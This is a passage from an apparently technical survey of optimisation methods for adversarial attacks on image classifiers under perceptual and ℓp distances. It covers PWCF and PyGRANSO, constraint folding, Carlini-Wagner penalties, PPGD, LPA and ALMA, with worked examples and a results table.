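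One simple remedy is to add a little random noise at the start, which moves the starting point off the kink. Laidlaw and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each pixel value. Another is to square the distance, as in the original definition of LPIPS. Near $x$ the squared distance is about $\|J\delta\|_2^2$, which is smooth and has zero gradient at $x$. A budget of $\varepsilon^2$ on the squared distance allows exactly the same images as a budget of $\varepsilon$ on the distance. The zero gradient gives the optimiser no direction, but in the min-radius form the requirement to change the prediction supplies one.

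## The case for a general solver that needs only gradients almost everywhere

Liang and colleagues argue for using a general constrained solver because few distances outside the usual norms have a projection that is quick to compute, but nearly all have a gradient at almost every image. To attack a model under a new distance, a researcher usually has to design an algorithm for it, for example by finding an approximate projection. With a general solver, the researcher only has to write the loss and the distance as ordinary code, and the solver uses their values and gradients.

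Liang and colleagues also object to how existing attacks stop. APGD and FAB, two of the attacks in AutoAttack, run for a preset number of iterations, and their output does not show whether a longer run would have found a better image. They ran both past the default limits on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The iteration that produced the best result varied from image to image and mostly came after the default limit. Even the extended limits, 500 iterations for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, could be too short. A solver that measures how close it is to a stationary point and how far it is from satisfying the constraints lets the researcher decide whether to continue.

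PyGRANSO With Constraint-Folding (PWCF) combines the optimisation algorithm GRANSO, its deep-learning version PyGRANSO, and several adaptations for adversarial attacks. In its developers' tests, PWCF handled $\ell_{1.5}$, $\ell_8$ and LPIPS, and under LPIPS it found a successful attack on every image in the ImageNet-100 validation set. It isn't meant to beat the best attacks under the usual norms or to be used in adversarial training, since it can be about ten times slower than APGD on the max-loss form.

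### Why not Knitro or IPOPT

General constrained solvers have existed for decades. They accept problems of the form

$$\min_x \ g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(x) \le 0, \quad h_j(x) = 0 .$$

In the max-loss form, $g$ is the negative of the loss and one of the constraints is $d(x, x') - \varepsilon \le 0$. In the min-radius form, $g$ is the distance. The equality constraints could express further conditions, such as requiring an image altered under Wasserstein distance to keep its total brightness.

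Liang and colleagues grant that established solvers such as Knitro and IPOPT could in principle take both forms. Most of these solvers need the user to supply formulas for the gradients, which is impractical for a deep network, but automatic differentiation (software that computes gradients from a function's code) can supply the gradients instead. For Liang and colleagues, the decisive objection is that these solvers assume continuous gradients, whereas ReLU networks and the $\ell_\infty$ distance have kinks. *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) adds that the interior-point methods in Knitro and IPOPT can handle, at best, special kinds of non-smooth constraint.

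This argument rests on what the solvers were designed for, and Liang and colleagues report no runs of either one. The closest experiment is in Curtis, Mitchell and Overton (2016), *A BFGS-SQP method for nonsmooth, nonconvex, constrained optimization*, which introduced GRANSO's algorithm. They compared it with SNOPT, a well-regarded solver for smooth constrained problems, on the design of a controller that keeps several systems stable at once. The objective has many kinks near its minimum, and SNOPT reduced it the least of the four methods they ran. But Curtis and colleagues also note that BFGS, the core of their method, was not originally intended for functions with kinks. So the fact that a solver was designed for smooth problems doesn't determine how well it handles nonsmooth ones.

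### How GRANSO takes a step

An attack on a single pixel can illustrate the algorithm. Suppose the loss rises by 3 for every unit added to the pixel, and the budget allows an increase $\delta$ of at most 0.03. GRANSO minimises, so the objective is $f(\delta) = -3\delta$ and the constraint is $c(\delta) = \delta - 0.03 \le 0$. The solution is $\delta = 0.03$.

GRANSO first merges the objective and the constraints into one penalty function,

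$$\phi(x; \mu) = \mu f(x) + v(x), \qquad v(x) = \sum_i \max\{c_i(x), 0\} ,$$

where $v$ is the total violation and the weight $\mu$ sets how much the objective counts. In the example, $\phi$ has slope $-3\mu$ within the budget and $1 - 3\mu$ beyond it. If $\mu = 0.25$, these slopes are −0.75 and 0.25, so the minimum lies exactly at 0.03. If $\mu = 1$, the slope beyond the budget is −2, and $\phi$ keeps falling however far the pixel moves. Mathematicians call this penalty exact, because a small enough $\mu$ puts the minimum at the right answer and not merely near it. Squaring the violation would remove the kink at the budget but would also lose this property: with $\mu = 0.25$, the minimum would move to 0.405. An exact penalty has a kink at the edge of the allowed set even when the loss and the distance are smooth, so its optimiser must cope with kinks in any case.

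To choose a direction, GRANSO replaces the objective and the constraints by straight-line approximations at the current point $x_k$, adds a curvature term, and solves

$$\min_{d, s} \ \mu \big( f(x_k) + \nabla f(x_k)^\top d \big) + \sum_i s_i + \tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H_k d \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(x_k) + \nabla c_i(x_k)^\top d \le s_i, \quad s_i \ge 0 .$$

Here $d$ is the proposed move, $s_i$ is the violation of constraint $i$ that the approximations predict after it, and the matrix $H_k$ is an estimate of the curvature of $\phi$, initially the identity matrix. In practice, GRANSO solves an equivalent problem with one unknown multiplier $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, for each constraint, and then recovers the move as

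$$d = -H_k^{-1} \Big( \mu \nabla f(x_k) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla c_i(x_k) \Big) .$$

For the single pixel, starting at $\delta = 0$ with $\mu = 1$ and $H = 1$, the multiplier is 1 and the move is $3 - 1 = 2$, which would overshoot the budget by 1.97.

A steering procedure guards against such moves. If the proposed direction isn't predicted to make enough progress towards satisfying the constraints, GRANSO solves the same problem with $\mu = 0$, ignoring the objective, to find how much progress is possible. It then repeatedly lowers $\mu$ by a fixed factor until the predicted progress is at least a set share of that amount, or it reaches a set number of tries. In the example, the pixel starts within the budget and the direction for $\mu = 0$ is zero, so any move with a predicted violation is unacceptable. If the factor is one half, $\mu = 0.5$ gives a move of 0.5, which is still too long,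 and $\mu = 0.25$ then gives exactly 0.03.

The weight $\mu$ never rises again. A simpler scheme would keep $\mu$ fixed for a while and restart with a lower value whenever the result breaks the constraints. When Curtis and colleagues tried a version of this on their controller problem, it took well over 100 iterations to make real progress towards a solution that satisfied the constraints.

With a direction in hand, a line search decides how far to go. It accepts a step length $t$ that satisfies both Armijo-Wolfe conditions,

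$$\phi(x_k + t d) \le \phi(x_k) + a \, t \, \nabla \phi(x_k)^\top d, \qquad \nabla \phi(x_k + t d)^\top d \ge b \, \nabla \phi(x_k)^\top d ,$$

with constants $0 < a < b < 1$. The Armijo condition, on the left, demands a decrease in proportion to the length of the step, which rules out steps that are too long. The Wolfe condition, on the right, demands that the downhill slope has flattened or turned uphill, which rules out steps that are too short.

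These conditions are useful at a kink. Suppose a line search on $\phi(z) = |z|$ starts at 0.25 and moves left. The slope stays the same until the step passes zero, so the Wolfe condition rejects every step shorter than 0.25. The Armijo condition rejects steps longer than a little under 0.5. An accepted step therefore lands on the far side of the kink, which gives the algorithm the slope on both sides.

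After each step GRANSO updates its estimate of curvature with the BFGS formula, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. The formula makes the new matrix agree with the latest change in gradient:

$$H_{k+1} (x_{k+1} - x_k) = \nabla \phi(x_{k+1}) - \nabla \phi(x_k) .$$

With one variable, $H$ is the change in slope divided by the distance moved. For the smooth function $z^2$, it is always 2. For $|z|$, a step of 0.001 across the kink changes the slope by 2, so $H = 2000$. Because the direction contains $H^{-1}$, later moves across the kink become short, while moves along it can stay long. Curtis and colleagues cite earlier work on unconstrained problems where such extreme curvature estimates helped.

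Since the gradient need not vanish at a kink, GRANSO's stopping test keeps the gradients from recent points that lie close together and looks for a combination of them that nearly cancels out. Leaving aside constraints and curvature, suppose that the recent gradients are $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, 0.1)$. Each is longer than 1, but their average is $(0, 0.1)$, with length 0.1. Stored gradients of this kind stand in for the Clarke subdifferential, which is hard to compute directly. The full test solves a second quadratic problem to find weights $\sigma$ and $\lambda$, and forms

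$$d_\diamond = H_k^{-1} \, [\, G, J_1, \dots, J_p \,] \begin{bmatrix} \sigma \\ \lambda \end{bmatrix} ,$$

where the columns of $G$ are recent gradients of the objective and those of $J_i$ are recent gradients of constraint $i$. GRANSO stops when the length of $d_\diamond$ and the total violation both fall below tolerances that the user has set.

A competing method, SQP-GS, is proven to converge to stationary points, but at every iteration it has to sample a number of gradients proportional to the number of variables, which means thousands of backpropagations per step for a CIFAR-10 image. Curtis and colleagues gave up the proof for speed, and they state that their method has no convergence guarantee. They support it instead with tests on 200 controller-design problems, half of which involve functions that are not locally Lipschitz. The two problems they describe in most detail have 46 and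 26 variables, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so good results on the test problems are only indirect evidence about attacks on images.

### From GRANSO to PyGRANSO

GRANSO is written in MATLAB and requires the user to derive every gradient by hand. PyGRANSO moves the algorithm to PyTorch, a standard deep learning library that supplies automatic differentiation and runs on graphics processors. PyGRANSO also accepts matrices and larger arrays as variables, while GRANSO takes one long vector. It can pass the quadratic problems to OSQP, a fast free solver.

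Liang, Mitchell and Sun include an LPIPS attack among their demonstrations. The user declares a variable with the shape of the image and writes a short function that returns the margin loss as the objective and the LPIPS distance minus 0.5 as the constraint. To attack under another distance, the user would replace the line that computes LPIPS. The demonstration doesn't restrict pixel values to between 0 and 1, which a real attack must do, and enforcing that restriction takes a lot of computation.

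The curvature matrix can also take a lot of memory. It has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image but about 22.7 billion for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which would fill some 180 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Limited-memory BFGS stores only a record of recent steps instead of the matrix. In July 2022, GLOVEX's *NCVX Package*, the home page of the Minnesota group that develops the software, announced that this option now used less memory, with problems of about 15,000 variables fitting into 14 gigabytes. The same release fixed failures in the steering procedure and added examples of $\ell_p$ and perceptual attacks on ImageNet pictures.

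### Constraint folding

Liang and colleagues found that unmodified PyGRANSO can converge slowly and to poor solutions when applied to attacks. One reason is the number of constraints. For a CIFAR-10 image, the condition $x' \in [0,1]^n$ stands for 6,144 inequalities, an upper and a lower limit on each of 3,072 values. GRANSO's direction problem has an unknown for each inequality. Its stopping test has an unknown for each pair of an inequality and a stored gradient, so with 20 stored gradients there would be more than 120,000 unknowns.

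Constraint folding combines many constraints into one. An equality $h_j(x) = 0$ is the same as $|h_j(x)| \le 0$, and an inequality $c_i(x) \le 0$ is the same as $\max\{c_i(x), 0\} \le 0$. All the left-hand sides are now zero or positive, so a single function can combine them,

$$\mathcal{F}\big( |h_1(x)|, \dots, |h_q(x)|, \ \max\{c_1(x), 0\}, \dots, \max\{c_p(x), 0\} \big) \le 0 ,$$

provided that $\mathcal{F}$ is zero only when all its inputs are zero. PWCF uses the Euclidean length.

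Take three constraints, $x'_1 \le 1$, $x'_2 \ge 0$ and $x'_3 \le 1$, and an image in which these pixels have the values 1.03, −0.04 and 0.60.

1. Write each constraint with zero on the right: $c_1 = x'_1 - 1 = 0.03$, $c_2 = -x'_2 = 0.04$ and $c_3 = x'_3 - 1 = -0.40$.
2. Replace negative values by zero, because a constraint with room to spare shouldn't offset a broken one. This leaves 0.03, 0.04 and 0.
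3. Take the Euclidean length: $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0} = 0.05$.

The folded constraint requires this number to be zero, which is true exactly when all three original constraints hold. The number's gradient with respect to the pixels is $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$. A step of length 0.05 in the opposite direction lowers the first pixel to 1.00, raises the second to 0 and leaves the third alone.

Folding introduces a kink, because the folded constraint's gradient has length 1 wherever a constraint is broken and length 0 where all of them hold. A solver that assumes smooth constraints would gain little from folding, which is one reason it suits GRANSO. Liang and colleagues note that engineers have long used folding to handle many design constraints, but that it seems rare in machine learning. They fold each group of constraints separately, leaving one constraint each for the pixel limits, the distance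 and the decision boundary. On one CIFAR-10 image, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, reaching an acceptable solution took far fewer iterations and far less time with folding than without it.

### The other adaptations

Folding also helps with the $\ell_\infty$ distance. The gradient of $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is non-zero only at the pixel with the largest change, or at several pixels if they tie, so an optimiser following it may correct only a handful of pixels per iteration. PWCF therefore replaces $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ with limits on the individual pixels, $-\varepsilon \le x'_i - x_i \le \varepsilon$, and folds those. If $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and four pixels have changed by 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, the original constraint has gradient $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The excesses over the limit are 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so the folded constraint has a gradient of about $(0.82, 0.41, 0.41, 0)$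 and corrects all three pixels that exceed the limit at once. This change, too, made the attack much faster on the CIFAR-10 image that Liang and colleagues show.

In the min-radius form the distance is the objective, so it can't go into a folded constraint directly. For $\ell_\infty$, PWCF introduces an extra variable $t$, minimises it, and requires $|x'_i - x_i| \le t$ for every pixel. For $\ell_1$, it gives each pixel its own bound:

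$$\min_{x', t} \ \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le t_i, \quad \max_{i \ne y} f^i_\theta(x') \ge f^y_\theta(x'), \quad x' \in [0,1]^n .$$

At the solution each $t_i$ equals the size of that pixel's change, so the sum is the $\ell_1$ distance. The number of variables doubles, but the objective is now a sum without kinks, and the kinks of the absolute values move into a folded constraint. Liang and colleagues justify the $\ell_1$ version by its results: it found a smaller radius than the original formulation on 17 of 18 CIFAR-10 images, mostly by a wide margin.

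The $\ell_\infty$ version needs a further correction because its objective is much smaller than its folded constraint can be. The objective $t$ is around 0.01 to 0.03, whereas the folded constraint is the length of a vector with thousands of entries. If each of 3,072 pixels exceeds its limit by only 0.01, the folded value is about 0.55. Steering can reduce the weight of the objective but never increase it, so the solver may mostly reduce the constraint violation and barely shrink $t$. PWCF therefore minimises $t\sqrt{n}$, which for CIFAR-10 multiplies the objective by about 55. In the example that Liang and colleagues plot, the line search failed at around the 25th iteration without rescaling, and the solver stopped at a much larger radius than the rescaled version found.

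The max-loss form has the opposite imbalance. Cross-entropy and the margin loss have no upper limit, so the solver can keep raising the loss while making little progress towards the budget. PWCF therefore clips both losses. It clips the margin loss at 0.01, because any positive margin already means that the model is wrong. It clips cross-entropy at $\ln N_c$, where $N_c$ is the number of classes. This limit is about 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. Above it, the model gives the correct class a probability below $1/N_c$, so some other class must have a higher one. An earlier version of the work, *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (2022), clipped cross-entropy at 10. On one CIFAR-10 image under $\ell_2$, PWCF with clipping found a successful attack within the budget in a few iterations, but without clipping it made slow progress towards the budget. Even with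 clipping, PWCF with cross-entropy remained a weak attack under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the growth of that loss's gradient.

Clipping also limits what the stopping test can show. The loss is flat beyond the cut-off, so any image within the budget that fools the model by a margin of more than 0.01 counts as stationary. When an attack succeeds, the test therefore confirms the success but cannot show whether a more damaging image exists. The test is more useful for failed attacks, where it distinguishes a search that has settled from one that ran out of iterations.

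The last adaptation deals with poor starting points. PWCF runs $k$ iterations from each of $R$ random points. It picks the result with the best objective among those that satisfy the constraints, or the one with the smallest violation if none do. It then restarts from that result's starting point and continues until the stopping test passes or it reaches $K$ iterations. The basic settings use $R = 10$ for both forms, with $k = 20$ and $K = 400$ for max-loss (at most 600 iterations per image in total) and $k = 50$ and $K = 4000$ for min-radius. Random starts also avoid the kink that LPIPS has at the unaltered image.

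Liang and colleagues set both tolerances at 0.01 because the objective improved only marginally after that in the runs they plot. But 0.01 is significant for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03. A single value in a CIFAR-10 image could exceed its limit by a third of the budget and the image would still pass, although the excess would be less than 0.0002 per value if spread evenly over all 3,072.

According to the 2022 abstract, PWCF finds good solutions without delicate tuning of hyperparameters. It spares the user from choosing a step size but adds other settings, including two tolerances, the clipping level and the numbers $R$, $k$ and $K$, which Liang and colleagues suggest choosing by trial on a small sample. Apart from the 18 images for $\ell_1$, each of their comparisons with and without an adaptation shows a single image. The claim of generality also needs qualifying, because PWCF rewrites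 the problem specially for $\ell_\infty$, and for $\ell_1$ in the min-radius form, two of the three distances that already have specialised attacks. It uses every other distance exactly as the user wrote it, so the user has to notice and fix any sparse gradients or awkward scaling in a new one.

### Later versions and uses

The solver's GitHub page, sun-umn's *PyGRANSO*, now lists a version 2.0 maintained by Ryan Devera. This version requires PyTorch 2.8 or newer and includes notes on lower-precision arithmetic and on compiling the user's functions for speed. The page still describes the solver as a port of GRANSO based on the same BFGS-SQP algorithm.

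A more substantial change comes from outside the group, in *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly, 2026). Ordinary automatic differentiation follows only the branch that the program took. When $a = b$, code for $\max(a, b)$ may return either one, and the gradient depends on that arbitrary choice. The paper's software finds the branches that the program took or nearly took, and computes a gradient for each. The paper connects this software to PyGRANSO so that the search direction and the line search allow for the worst case among these gradients.

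One of their tests was to minimise

$$8\,|x_1^2 - x_2| + (1 - x_1)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sqrt{2}\,x_1 \le 1, \quad 2x_2 \le 1 ,$$

starting from $(1, 1)$, a point that lies on the kink and breaks both constraints. Unmodified PyGRANSO failed before it had accepted a single step. The modified solver reached a stationary point that satisfied the constraints in 18 iterations. On a second problem, with three variables, the modification cut the number of function evaluations from 67 to 3.

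Hückelheim and colleagues present these two problems as illustrations, not as a broad comparison. The method would be hard to apply to an image classifier in its current form, because the number of branch combinations can double with every near-tie. Ten near-ties can give 1,024 gradients, and a network may have thousands of ReLU units. The method also wouldn't remove the kink of LPIPS at the original image, which comes from a Euclidean length and has infinitely many possible slopes at zero rather than a few branches. The failure at $(1, 1)$ still matters for attacks, because it shows that a kink of zero volume can stop PyGRANSO if the search starts there.

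### What the requirement covers

The 2023 abstract by Liang and colleagues mainly requires a distance that is differentiable almost everywhere, but the formal problem in the body of the paper, which PyGRANSO solves, also requires a continuous objective and continuous constraints. Curtis and colleagues require functions that are continuously differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the gradient must also vary without jumps outside a set of zero volume, and *NCVX* repeats this condition. For distances built from standard operations, this stronger condition on the gradient rarely matters. The continuity of the distance itself does matter, because it rules out the $\ell_0$ count and CIEDE2000, which are differentiable almost everywhere but have jumps.

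The stated range of $\ell_p$ distances also varies. One version of the abstract of *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* gives $p \ge 0$. The paper's text gives $p > 0$, with a footnote that excludes $\ell_0$, and its conclusion gives $p \ge 1$. The abstract of a later published version gives $p > 0$. *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a workshop paper on the same solver, gives $p \ge 1$.

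These ranges describe different problems, because the slope with respect to a single pixel never exceeds 1 when $p \ge 1$ but has no limit when $p$ is below 1. Distances with $p$ between 0 and 1 still satisfy every version of the smoothness condition, since they are continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested $p$ values of 1, 1.5, 2, 8 and infinity. None is below 1, so their experiments support only the narrowest of the ranges.

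## The case for penalty and Lagrangian attacks on perceptual distances

An attack can also avoid a constrained solver by adding the constraint to the objective as a weighted penalty and taking ordinary gradient steps on the total, much as in training a network. These steps skip GRANSO's quadratic problems and stationarity test, so they need little computation even on a large photograph. The weight is difficult to choose because the result breaks the constraint if the weight is too small, and the penalty swamps the rest of the objective if it is too large.

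### Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack

Carlini and Wagner set the pattern in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They looked for the smallest change that makes a network choose a particular wrong label $t$, and replaced that condition with a function $g$ that is zero exactly when the attack has succeeded:

$$\min_{x'} \ d(x, x') + c \, g(x'), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big\{ \max_{i \ne t} f^i_\theta(x') - f^t_\theta(x'), \ 0 \Big\} .$$

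Suppose the attacker can change only one pixel, by $\delta$, that the distance is $\delta^2$, and that $g = \max\{0.6 - 20\delta, 0\}$, so the attack succeeds from $\delta = 0.03$. Below that point the total, $\delta^2 + cg$, has slope $2\delta - 20c$, which is zero at $\delta = 10c$. With $c = 0.001$ the search settles at 0.01 and fails. The smallest weight that works is $c = 0.003$. With $c = 1$ the minimum is still at 0.03, but the attack term now has a slope of 20 and the distance term a slope of at most 0.06, so the distance has almost no effect on the first steps. This does no harm with one pixel, but with thousands the search can end at an adversarial example that is farther away than necessary.

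Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that succeeds. On MNIST, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best $c$ on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%. The search takes a lot of computation. When they compared candidates for $g$, they ran 20 rounds with 10,000 gradient steps in each. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had used, did badly in this comparison because its slope was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the descent was then far too large by the end.

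Carlini and Wagner keep pixels between 0 and 1 by writing each one as $x'_i = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and optimising $w_i$, which can take any value.

Gradient steps on this objective worked for $\ell_2$ but not for the other two distances in the paper. The $\ell_0$ count has no useful gradient, and the search oscillated with $\ell_\infty$ because the distance term reduces only the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, a step reduces the first, which may leave the second larger, and the next step then reverses them again. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with the sum of each change's excess over a threshold $\tau$, and lowered $\tau$ by 10% after each successful round. PWCF rewrites $\ell_\infty$ for the same purpose, so both approaches have to reformulate the distance before optimising it.

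### Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent

LPIPS is a better candidate for gradient steps, because its gradient generally spreads over the whole image. Laidlaw and colleagues built three attacks that use it, all for the max-loss form. The first, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), keeps the structure of PGD rather than using a penalty, and approximates the two parts that LPIPS makes hard, the choice of step and the projection.

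In Euclidean distance, the step of a given length that raises the loss most points along the gradient. Under LPIPS it doesn't, because the features respond more strongly to some pixels than to others. Let $v$ be the gradient of the margin loss at the current image and $J$ the matrix of slopes of the features. Replacing both the loss and the features with straight-line approximations gives

$$\max_\delta \ v^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta, \qquad \text{with solution} \qquad \delta^* = \eta \, \frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} v}{\|J (J^\top J)^{-1} v\|_2} .$$

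In a two-pixel example with $v = (1, 1)$, the features respond twice as strongly to the first pixel as to the second, so $J = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $(J^\top J)^{-1} v = (0.25, 1)$. For a step of LPIPS length $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives $\delta^* \approx (0.022, 0.089)$, which raises the loss by about 0.112. A plain gradient step of the same LPIPS length is about $(0.045, 0.045)$ and raises the loss by about 0.089. The first step raises the loss more because it mostly changes the second pixel, to which the features are less sensitive.

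The matrix $J^\top J$ has as many entries as GRANSO's curvature matrix, so PPGD never builds it. It solves $J^\top J \delta = v$ by the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. To compute each product, the program moves the image a thousandth of the way along the vector, records how the features change, and backpropagates that change to the pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues stop the conjugate gradient method after five iterations, so the step is approximate even for the linearised problem.

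If the new image lies outside the budget, PPGD brings it back in one of two ways. The bisection method searches the straight line between the new image and the original, halving the interval ten times to find where the distance equals the budget. Newton's method moves the image against the gradient of the distance, by the amount that would bring the distance just under the budget if the distance were linear. If the distance is 0.58, the budget is 0.5 and the gradient has length 2, the excess is 0.08. Adding an overshoot of 0.01 gives a move of $0.09 / 2 = 0.045$, which would reduce the distance to 0.49 under the linear approximation. Two or three such moves are usually enough.

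Neither method finds the nearest allowed image, and the choice between them affects the attack's strength. On an ImageNet-100 model trained against LPIPS attacks, PPGD left 45.2% accuracy with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method, at a budget of 0.5 and with distances computed from AlexNet's features. With distances computed from the attacked network's own features and a budget of 0.25, bisection gave the stronger attack, leaving 43.3% accuracy compared with 49.7% for Newton's method. The paper's appendix describes each method, in different places, as the one used throughout.

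### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack and its fast variant

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) moves the budget into the objective:

$$\max_{x'} \ \ell(y, f_\theta(x')) - \lambda \max\{0, \ d(x, x') - \varepsilon\} .$$

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows in proportion to the excess beyond it. This is an exact penalty like GRANSO's, except that the weight multiplies the violation instead of the objective. If the loss can rise by at most 3 per unit of LPIPS near the edge of the budget, any $\lambda$ above 3 makes the penalty for going over the edge larger than the gain in loss. Nobody knows this rate in advance, so LPA tries a series of weights.

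1. Add a little random noise to the original image and set $\lambda = 0.01$.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole objective and scale it to Euclidean length 1.
3. Move the image by 0.1 in that direction as a trial, and divide the resulting LPIPS distance by 0.1. The quotient $m$ estimates how fast LPIPS grows in that direction.
4. Take a step of length $\eta / m$, which should be a step of LPIPS length $\eta$. Over a round, $\eta$ shrinks from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon / 10$.
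5. At the end of the round, multiply $\lambda$ by 10 if the image is outside the budget.
6. Run five rounds in all, each starting from the last image, and project the final image if it is still outside.

In the example with a slope of 3, rounds with $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 can all end outside the budget, and the fourth, with $\lambda = 10$, turns the search back towards it. Because step 2 fixes the length of the gradient, $\lambda$ affects only the direction of a step. Near the edge of the budget, the search therefore tends to zigzag, increasing the loss when inside the budget and moving back towards it when outside. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the last steps still have an LPIPS length of about 0.05, so an image can end up slightly outside the budget and need the projection.

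Laidlaw and colleagues use 40 steps per round in their tests. By their formula, an attack that uses AlexNet to measure distance then takes about 600 forward and 400 backward passes through the two networks. That is too slow for training, so Fast-LPA runs a single round, raises $\lambda$ smoothly from 1 to 10 during that round, and drops the projection. In their training runs, the round has ten steps. These take 21 forward and 11 backward passes when the attacked network is also used to compute LPIPS, compared with ten of each for PGD.

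Fast-LPA can return images outside the budget, so the paper that introduced it uses it only for perceptual adversarial training, not for evaluation. On CIFAR-10, training with it at a budget of 0.4 gave results close to those from training at 0.5 with a projection added, which suggests the overshoot is substantial.

### How ALMA adjusts the weight

The best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models, according to Rony and colleagues, so any fixed series wastes effort on most images. Their attack, the Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA), adjusts the weight at every iteration. It solves the min-radius form, with a constraint value

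$$s(x') = \frac{f^y_\theta(x') - \max_{i \ne y} f^i_\theta(x')}{\text{largest logit} - \text{third-largest logit}} ,$$

which is Croce and Hein's rescaled margin with the sign reversed. It is negative exactly when the model is wrong.

An ordinary smooth penalty needs a very large weight to enforce a constraint. An augmented Lagrangian method avoids this by learning a multiplier, an estimate of the weight at which the constraint just holds. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also applies this method to a single perturbation meant to work on many inputs, with $\ell_2$ as the distance and extra constraints from the application. The paper notes that the multipliers make infinite penalty weights unnecessary, while the squared penalty terms guide the search when the multiplier estimates are still poor.

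ALMA minimises $d(x, x') + P(s(x'), \rho, \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the multiplier and $\rho$ controls how sharply the cost rises. A valid $P$ must have a slope in $s$ that is continuous and never negative, and that equals $\mu$ at $s = 0$. As $\rho$ grows, the slope must tend to infinity where the constraint fails and to zero where it holds. Rony and colleagues chose

$$P(s, \rho, \mu) = \begin{cases} \mu s + \mu\rho s^2 + \frac{1}{6}\rho^2 s^3 & \text{if } s \ge 0, \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu s}{1 - \rho s} & \text{if } s < 0, \end{cases}$$

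whose slope is $\mu + 2\mu\rho s + \frac{1}{2}\rho^2 s^2$ on the first branch and $\mu / (1 - \rho s)^2$ on the second. The new multiplier is this slope at the current image. It rises while the model is still right and falls once the model is wrong.

A textbook method would minimise the whole expression nearly to convergence before each update of $\mu$. This takes too long for an attack, so ALMA updates the image and the multiplier together, once per iteration. The price is instability, because $\mu$ now reacts to every passing image and can spike. ALMA damps the spikes with a moving average:

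$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \alpha \mu + (1 - \alpha) \hat\mu, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{\partial P}{\partial s}(s, \rho, \mu) .$$

Start with $\mu = \rho = 1$, the values in the paper, and $\alpha = 0.9$.

1. The original image has logits 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, so $s = (5 - 3)/(5 - 1) = 0.5$. The slope is $\hat\mu = 1 + 1 + 0.125 = 2.125$, and the new multiplier is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2.125 = 1.1125$.
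2. Suppose the next image fools the model, with $s = -0.25$. The slope is $\hat\mu = 1.1125 / 1.25^2 = 0.712$, and the new multiplier is $0.9 \times 1.1125 + 0.1 \times 0.712 \approx 1.07$.

Without averaging, the multiplier would have risen to 2.125 and then fallen to 1.36. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would have risen to 1.56 and then fallen to 1.28. Rony and colleagues use 0.5 for runs of 100 iterations, which are too short for slow adjustment, and 0.9 for runs of 1,000. On the one MNIST image they plot, averaging with $\alpha = 0.9$ reduced the final $\ell_2$ distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

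The other parameter, $\rho$, changes less often. Every ten iterations, ALMA multiplies $\rho$ by 1.2 if the attack has not yet succeeded and $s$ has not fallen by at least 5%. The step size also adapts to the distance. A short search picks the initial step size so that the first step produces a set distance, such as 0.001 for LPIPS or 0.05 for CIEDE2000. The step size stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then decays to a hundredth of its starting value. ALMA clips pixels to the valid range after each step and returns the closest successful image it found. To use a new distance, a researcher has to supply the distance and a rough idea of its scale.

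### ALMA's results on perceptual distances

Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the median distance after 100 and 1,000 iterations. In every case, at least 99.8% of the attacks succeeded. The first two CIFAR-10 models are Wide ResNets and the other four are ResNet-50s.

| Model | CIEDE2000 | LPIPS × 100 | (1 − SSIM) × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
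| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.12 | 0.4 / 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against $\ell_\infty$ | 3.65 / 2.08 | 6.76 / 1.01 | 7.5 / 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against $\ell_2$ | 1.94 / 1.58 | 7.66 / 1.82 | 4.1 / 2.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.044 / 0.005 |
| ImageNet, trained against $\ell_2$ | 1.51 / 1.34 | 3.96 / 2.90 | 1.61 / 0.56 |
| ImageNet, trained against $\ell_\infty$ | 1.61 / 1.46 | 2.99 / 2.11 | 0.87 / 0.28 |

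The CIEDE2000 figures accumulate the colour differences of all pixels, so a total of 0.14 means that every pixel's difference is far below 1, the level at which people begin to notice it. The LPIPS figures are harder to place on an absolute scale because the paper gives no formula. It cites Zhang and colleagues for the distance and follows Laidlaw and colleagues in using AlexNet, but the two groups' versions differ by a square root.

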